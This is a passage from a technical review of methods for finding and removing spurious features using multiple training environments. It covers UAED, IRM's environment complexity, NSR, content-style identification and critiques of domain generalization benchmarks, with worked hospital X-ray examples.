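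Examples close to the wrong centre are a sign that some strong feature conflicts with the label, but that feature may not be spurious. As with Learning to Split, someone has to look at the examples to find out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not apply to weaker biases.

### Generating the environments

Instead of dividing the existing data, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, create environments by transforming it, for example by recolouring digits or rotating them. Their method, UAED, learns which transformations to apply while it trains the classifier. With $\gamma$ for a transformation, $\Pi_\phi$ for the learned distribution over transformations and $\Pi_0$ for a fixed starting distribution, the objective is

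$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb E_{\gamma\sim\Pi_\phi}\big[R^{e(\gamma)}(\theta)\big]+\eta\,\mathcal P(\theta;\Pi_\phi)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_\phi\,\Vert\,\Pi_0)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $R^{e(\gamma)}$ for its loss in the environment that $\gamma$ creates. $\mathcal P$ is the penalty of an existing method such as IRM, and the last term keeps the learned distribution close to the starting one.

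EIIL looks for the environments that are worst for the classifier, but this formula also minimizes over $\phi$, which favours easy environments. Matymov and colleagues describe the environments found on Colored MNIST as those that maximize the IRM penalty, but one of their own experiments fits the formula better than that description. With the last term, colour disagreed with the label in 35% of cases on average in the learned environments. Removing the term lowered this share to 20%, which makes colour a more useful shortcut, and lowered worst-case accuracy from 72.3% to 67.5%.

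The full method reached 72.3%, compared with 66.8% for IRM on the usual environments, where colour disagrees in 10% and 20% of cases. But IRM reached 72.2% when the researchers hand-picked disagreement rates of 20% and 80%. On rotated digits, UAED with the IRM penalty reached 94.2%, compared with 65.8% for ordinary IRM. Much of this gap probably comes from seeing the test rotations in training, since UAED could generate all five and IRM trained on only two of them.

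On Waterbirds, UAED with group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 86.0% for group DRO in earlier work and 88.0% for DISC. With a smaller network, worst-group accuracy was 78.0% with or without learning the distribution. Matymov and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training, so the method still needed group labels.

They prove that moving from the learned mixture of environments to a new one raises the classifier's average loss by at most $\sqrt{\rho/2}$, where $\rho$ is now the largest allowed KL divergence between the two mixtures. For a single test environment, such as the one in Colored MNIST where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, the divergence from a continuous distribution is infinite (own calculation), so the guarantee does not apply.

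UAED replaces environment labels with a list of transformations that should not change the class label. Choosing to recolour digits, for example, assumes that colour is irrelevant, and the method learns only how much to recolour them. This assumption is easier to check than the others, because a person can look at the transformed images and see whether the labels are still right.

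## How many environments are needed, and how they must differ

Comparing environments fails if there are too few or if they differ in the wrong way, whether they are recorded, inferred or generated. A researcher comparing hospitals may need only two, or more than exist, depending on the method and the number of spurious features.

The table lists what each method needs in theory, given unlimited data in each environment. Researchers call the required number of environments a method's environment complexity. $d_s$ is the number of independent directions along which the spurious features vary.

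| Method | Environments | What must change | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict then Interpolate | 2 | How strongly the unstable feature predicts the label | How the stable features relate to the label |
| TOFU | 2, in the source task | The same | The same, and the target task must share the unstable feature |
| IRM, linear model | $d_s+1$ | The spurious features' class means, in enough directions | The stable features' distribution within each class |
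| Iterative feature matching | A number that grows with $\log d_s$ | The spurious features' covariances, partly at random | The stable features' means and covariances within each class |
| ISR-Mean | $d_s+1$ | The spurious features' class means, in $d_s$ directions | The stable features' class means |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | The spurious features' variance within a class | The stable features' covariance within a class |
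| NSR | 3, at unequal distances from the reference | The spurious features' averages | The stable features' whole distribution |

A method that needs only two environments works only if every spurious feature predicts the label better in one than in the other. If the metal token on X-rays predicts pneumonia better in one hospital than in the other, but image brightness predicts it equally well in both, comparing the hospitals can reveal only the token.

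### Why IRM needs so many environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows when IRM succeeds in the linear Gaussian model that ISR-Mean also uses. With more than $d_s$ environments, IRM finds the best classifier that uses only stable features, barring coincidences. With $d_s$ or fewer environments whose spurious means are linearly independent, the lowest-loss solution always uses spurious features.

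The reason is a matter of counting equations. Combine the spurious features into one number, using a list of weights $p$ of length 1. In environment $e$, this number has mean $\pm p^\top\mu_e$, depending on the label, and variance $\sigma_e^2$. The best classifier multiplies it by $2p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$. IRM accepts the combination if that multiplier is the same everywhere, which means that for some number $t$

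$$p^\top\mu_e=t\,\sigma_e^2\qquad\text{for } e=1,\dots,E$$

These are $E$ equations in $d_s+1$ unknowns (the weights and $t$). They always have a nonzero solution if $E \le d_s$, and usually have none if $E$ is larger. Any combination that passes with $t\neq 0$ also helps predict the label in every training environment, so a classifier that includes it scores better under IRM.

The table shows an example with two spurious features, whose means are given for label $+1$ (own calculation).

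| | Means of the two spurious features | Variance of each | Mean and variance of their sum | Best multiplier for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Hospital 2 | 0 and 4 | 4 | 4 and 8 | 1 |
| Hospital 3 | 2 and 0 | 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 |

The sum is distributed very differently in the first two hospitals, but its best multiplier is the same in both, so the sum satisfies IRM's constraint. Suppose there is also one stable feature, with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and both labels are equally common. The classifier that adds this feature to the sum is 81% accurate in hospital 1 and 93% in hospital 2, compared with 69% for the stable feature alone. Its accuracy is only 39% in a new hospital that is like hospital 1 except that the first spurious feature has a mean of −1. Training on hospital 3 as well prevents this, because no combination of the spurious features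 has the same best multiplier in all three hospitals (own calculations).

IRM would even accept a classifier that used only the sum, which is 76% accurate in the first hospital and 92% accurate in the second. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a classifier can beat the stable one whenever the spurious features predict the label strongly enough.

The earlier condition for IRM, from Arjovsky and colleagues, requires more environments as the input gets larger. For an input with 1,000 dimensions and a representation with 10, it requires 1,090 environments. If only 20 of those input dimensions are spurious, the newer result requires 21 (own calculations). Even the newer requirement may be too high to meet, because Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more spurious dimensions than environments.

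IRM can fail even when environments differ in richer ways. Chen and colleagues proved that in the model behind iterative feature matching, where covariances are partly random, IRM can still use only spurious features when there are $d_s$ or fewer environments. They also constructed cases where any linear classifier that is accurate enough in every training environment is wrong at least half the time once the spurious means reverse.

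### When features mix in nonlinear ways

In photographs, features do not simply add up. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore also studied inputs that can be any function of the features, provided that it loses no information. They constructed a predictor that looks ideal during training and fails afterwards:

1. Around each training environment's spurious means, draw balls large enough to contain nearly all of its examples.
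2. Inside the balls, predict from the stable features only.
3. Outside the balls, predict from all features, as ERM would.

The IRM penalty is almost zero for this predictor because hardly any training examples fall outside the balls. If each ball's radius is 22% larger than the typical distance of an example from its mean, the theorem's upper bound on the share of examples outside the balls is 4% with 100 spurious dimensions and about 3 in 100 trillion with 1,000 (own calculation). With 1,000 dimensions, no realistic dataset would be large enough to reveal the second rule.

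In a new environment far from all the training environments, almost every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlation is also reversed strongly enough, the predictor gets about 97% of the examples wrong.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on IRM's objective, but not that training would find it. A network would have to learn to recognize the training hospitals and use a different rule everywhere else, and learning a single rule may be easier. Still, the result rules out a guarantee like the one for linear data, where $d_s+1$ environments are enough. More environments help only if they come close to covering all the environments that could arise, and Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM would then work about as well.

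### Two patterns of shifts

The same number of environments can be enough for one method and useless for another. Vlontzos and colleagues compared NSR with a simple score based on IRM, which examines one feature at a time. Suppose the environments shift a spurious feature $X$ by $\beta_e$, and both $X$ (before the shift) and the outcome $Y$ have mean zero. The score takes $aX$ as a prediction of $Y$ and measures how the squared error changes with $a$ at $a=1$:

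$$-2\big(\mathbb E[XY]-\mathbb E[X^2]\big)=\text{constant}+2\beta_e^2$$

The variance of this quantity across environments is $4\,\mathrm{Var}(\beta_e^2)$, so the score detects the feature only if the squared shifts differ. NSR detects it only if the distances from the reference environment differ. The table shows two patterns, with unit noise and the third environment as the reference (own calculation).

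| Shifts | Squared shifts | IRM score | Distances from the third environment | NSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 0.89 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 and 0 | 0.09 |

The IRM score detects the feature in the first pattern but misses it in the second, and NSR does the opposite. In simulations of the first pattern, the IRM score separated spurious from stable features perfectly (an AUROC of 1.00), while NSR did no better than chance (0.47). On the second pattern, NSR scored 1.00. The IRM score still reached 0.87, which Vlontzos and colleagues attribute to chance variation that differed between spurious and stable features.

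The IRM score misses the second pattern because $aX$ has no intercept. Lines fitted separately to each environment have the same slope but different intercepts. Invariant causal prediction, an older method, can use this difference, and in theory it detects both patterns. In the same simulations its AUROC was only about 0.76 on each, because three environments give a very noisy estimate of how much the intercepts vary.

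In the second pattern, the third environment is a copy of the second. NSR therefore needs only two environments that differ, and a researcher can make the third by splitting one of them at random. With shifts of 0 and 1, splitting the first environment raises the ratio from zero to 0.011 (own calculation). The split shows what the sensitivity is when nothing shifts, though it adds no information about the feature.

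The choice of an additional environment can matter a lot. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested methods on coloured digits, starting with environments where colour agreed with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of cases. When a fourth environment with 70% agreement was added, the methods still did far worse in their worst environment than in a typical one. This gap was considerably smaller when the fourth environment had 20% agreement instead.

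Much of that improvement may have come from pooling alone. When the 10% environment is used for testing, the average agreement in training is 80% with the 70% environment, which is above the 75% for shape. With the 20% environment, the average falls to 63%, so even ERM should favor shape (own calculation).

### Two errors that more patients cannot cure

Suppose that every training hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, which produces slightly different-looking images, and that this look agrees with the diagnosis of pneumonia 80% of the time in each hospital. IRM keeps this feature, ISR-Mean finds no difference in its class means between hospitals, and the feature's NSR is zero. The feature is useless at a new hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. Adding more patients from the training hospitals would only make the 80% estimate more precise.

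Adding hospitals helps only if one of them works differently. If 10% of hospitals work differently, there is a 59% chance that five hospitals chosen at random all follow the usual practice. It takes 29 hospitals to bring that chance below 5% (own calculation). Asking radiographers how they use their machines might find a suitable hospital much sooner.

The opposite error is to discard a useful feature because its relation to the label varies. Suppose a laboratory measurement agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases in one hospital and 80% in another, which takes its samples later, and that agreement is unlikely to fall below 75% in any hospital. If the best stable feature agrees with the diagnosis in 70% of cases, the measurement is the better predictor in every hospital, but a method that removes unstable features will discard it.

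More data make this error more likely. With 100 patients in each hospital, the difference between 90% and 80% is about two standard errors, and a conservative test might not detect it. With 10,000 patients in each, it is about 20 (own calculation).

Whether to keep the measurement depends on how unreliable it could become, which cannot be learned from the training hospitals alone. Similarly, Zuo and Wang cite earlier results showing that predicting only from the causes of an outcome is the safest choice if the other features can shift in sufficiently extreme ways. If the shifts are limited, other predictors can be more accurate.

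### Separating content from style

A related body of theory asks when several environments are enough to recover the underlying features themselves, even without class labels. It divides them into content, which all environments share, and style, which varies between them. In *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write an input from environment $n$ as

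$$x^{(n)}=g\big(c,s^{(n)}\big)$$

where $c$ is the content, $s^{(n)}$ the style, and $g$ an unknown smooth function that loses no information. The content must have the same distribution in every environment. If one hospital treats more pneumonia patients than another, pneumonia itself does not qualify as content.

Recovering the content also requires style to vary enough across environments. Any set of inputs that occurs in every environment and depends partly on style, such as all the bright X-rays, must appear in different proportions in at least two environments. The learned content then carries exactly the same information as the true content.

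To see why, suppose the learned content also encoded brightness. The learned content must have the same distribution in every hospital, so bright X-rays would have to be equally common in all of them, which the condition forbids.

The condition fails for Colored MNIST, where half the images are red in both environments (own calculation). Colour could therefore be mistaken for content, and the change in its role can be detected only by using the labels.

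The theory does not establish how many environments are enough. If style varies continuously, no finite number can satisfy the condition as literally stated, because a theorem by Lyapunov implies that some set of styles has probability exactly one half in every environment (own calculation). The argument about brightness requires the condition only for the sets that a wrong representation would produce, but a researcher cannot list those in advance.

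Recovering the style as well requires a further assumption. Some earlier results required content and style to be statistically independent, which rules out data in which camels usually stand on sand. Others required them to affect separate parts of the input, with style affecting fewer parts than content. The May 2026 result instead requires differential independence, meaning that a small change in content and a small change in style must alter the input in perpendicular directions.

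A metal token and a shadow on the lung meet this requirement because they occupy different pixels, however often they appear together. Two changes can also meet it when they affect the same pixels. For example, brightening two pixels equally is perpendicular to brightening one and darkening the other by the same amount.

The assumption can fail for brightness. Suppose that in an image of 100 pixels, a change in a shadow makes four pixels lighter, while a stronger exposure makes all 100 lighter. The angle between these changes is 78 degrees instead of 90 (own calculation). Timilsina and colleagues prove that the content is still recoverable in such cases, but that the learned style may contain traces of it. These traces do little harm if a method only discards style, but they matter more for methods like SFB, which need the unstable features to be free of stable ones.

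### Whether standard tests would reveal success

Researchers usually test these methods by training on several environments and measuring accuracy in another, a task called domain generalization. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a common testbed with seven datasets and nine algorithms. At the time, carefully tuned empirical risk minimization (ERM) matched the best published results across all the datasets. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since earlier comparisons had often used different rules.

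The result may mean that methods for removing spurious features do not work, or that using these features does not lower a classifier's score on the tests. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many popular benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in the new one, a pattern called accuracy on the line. They show that a test suited to measuring reliance on spurious correlations should not produce a strong pattern of this kind, but most leading benchmarks do.

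In Colored MNIST, a classifier that follows colour is 85% accurate on the pooled training data, and one that follows shape is 75% accurate. If colour agrees with the label 10% of the time in the test environment, the shape classifier is more accurate there. If colour agrees 80% of the time, the colour classifier is more accurate in both training and test. The shape classifier does better only in test environments where colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time (own calculation).

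Average accuracy can hide the failure even when the test data contain examples of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy on the line can result from pooling different kinds of test examples. Likewise, the classifier that used only the ground to tell cows from camels had higher average accuracy, although it misclassified every animal on unusual ground.

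Pretraining makes the tests still harder to interpret, because a network may already have seen the test environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) identified pretrained weights as a possible source of test-data leakage in DomainBed's procedure, and criticized testing on only one environment at a time. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that training images collected from the web are so varied that they may cover the test environments.

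Tests designed specifically for spurious correlations have another problem, which is that they disagree. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that in published results the best of 22 methods on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in varied contexts. They propose that a valid benchmark should satisfy three conditions:

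- ERM does much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods get different scores.
- The benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, Bell and colleagues compare how well two networks predict the worst group's labels, one trained with extra weight on rare groups and the other with ERM. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.15 for MultiNLI, so the spurious feature accounts for much of the difficulty of CelebA and Waterbirds but not of MultiNLI. MultiNLI also failed the third condition, which weakens the evidence from earlier sections' experiments on it. CelebA passed, but Bell and colleagues think researchers should stop using it because its labels reinforce harmful ideas about gender.

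Bell and colleagues advise choosing the method that does best on the benchmark most similar to one's own data. Over eight datasets, this gave an average worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 71.5% for group DRO, the best method on average over all the benchmarks. But always using ReSample, which balances the groups during training, gave 72.3% (own averages), so the advice has weak support. They also chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so their rankings apply to spurious features that someone has already labelled.

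### Checks on a given set of environments

A researcher who already has data from several hospitals can check several things before relying on a comparison:

1. **Do the hospitals differ by more than chance?** Shuffle the hospital labels among patients with the same diagnosis and recompute the differences many times. If the real differences are no larger than the shuffled ones, the hospitals may be too alike to compare.
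2. **In how many directions do they differ?** Apply PCA to the class averages. Vlontzos and colleagues suggest checking that a few directions account for most of the variation, but three hospitals can never show more than two, and the first always accounts for at least half (own calculation).
3. **Are the shifts large enough?** For NSR, Vlontzos and colleagues recommend shifts at least as large as the spread within an environment. In a simulation with five environments of 2,000 examples each, spurious features stood out from the noise once the largest shift reached about three quarters of that spread.
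4. **Do the known causes stay put?** Compare the averages of features that should matter for the diagnosis, such as age. If they differ between hospitals, ISR-Mean and NSR may flag them as spurious, and a method that compares their relation to the label is safer.
5. **Can the method find a planted feature?** Add a small mark to the X-rays that agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases in one hospital and 80% in another, then make the difference smaller until the method misses the mark. Natural features may be harder to find, so this gives an optimistic estimate.
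6. **Does ERM fail in a hospital left out of training?** Leave out each hospital in turn and look at the accuracy of separate groups of patients as well as the average. If ERM does equally well everywhere, these hospitals cannot show whether another method is more robust.

None of these checks can find a spurious feature that behaves the same way in every hospital. To find one, the researcher has to ask the people who collected the data what the hospitals have in common, such as the make of scanner or the rule for using portable machines, and then look for a hospital that differs in one of those respects.
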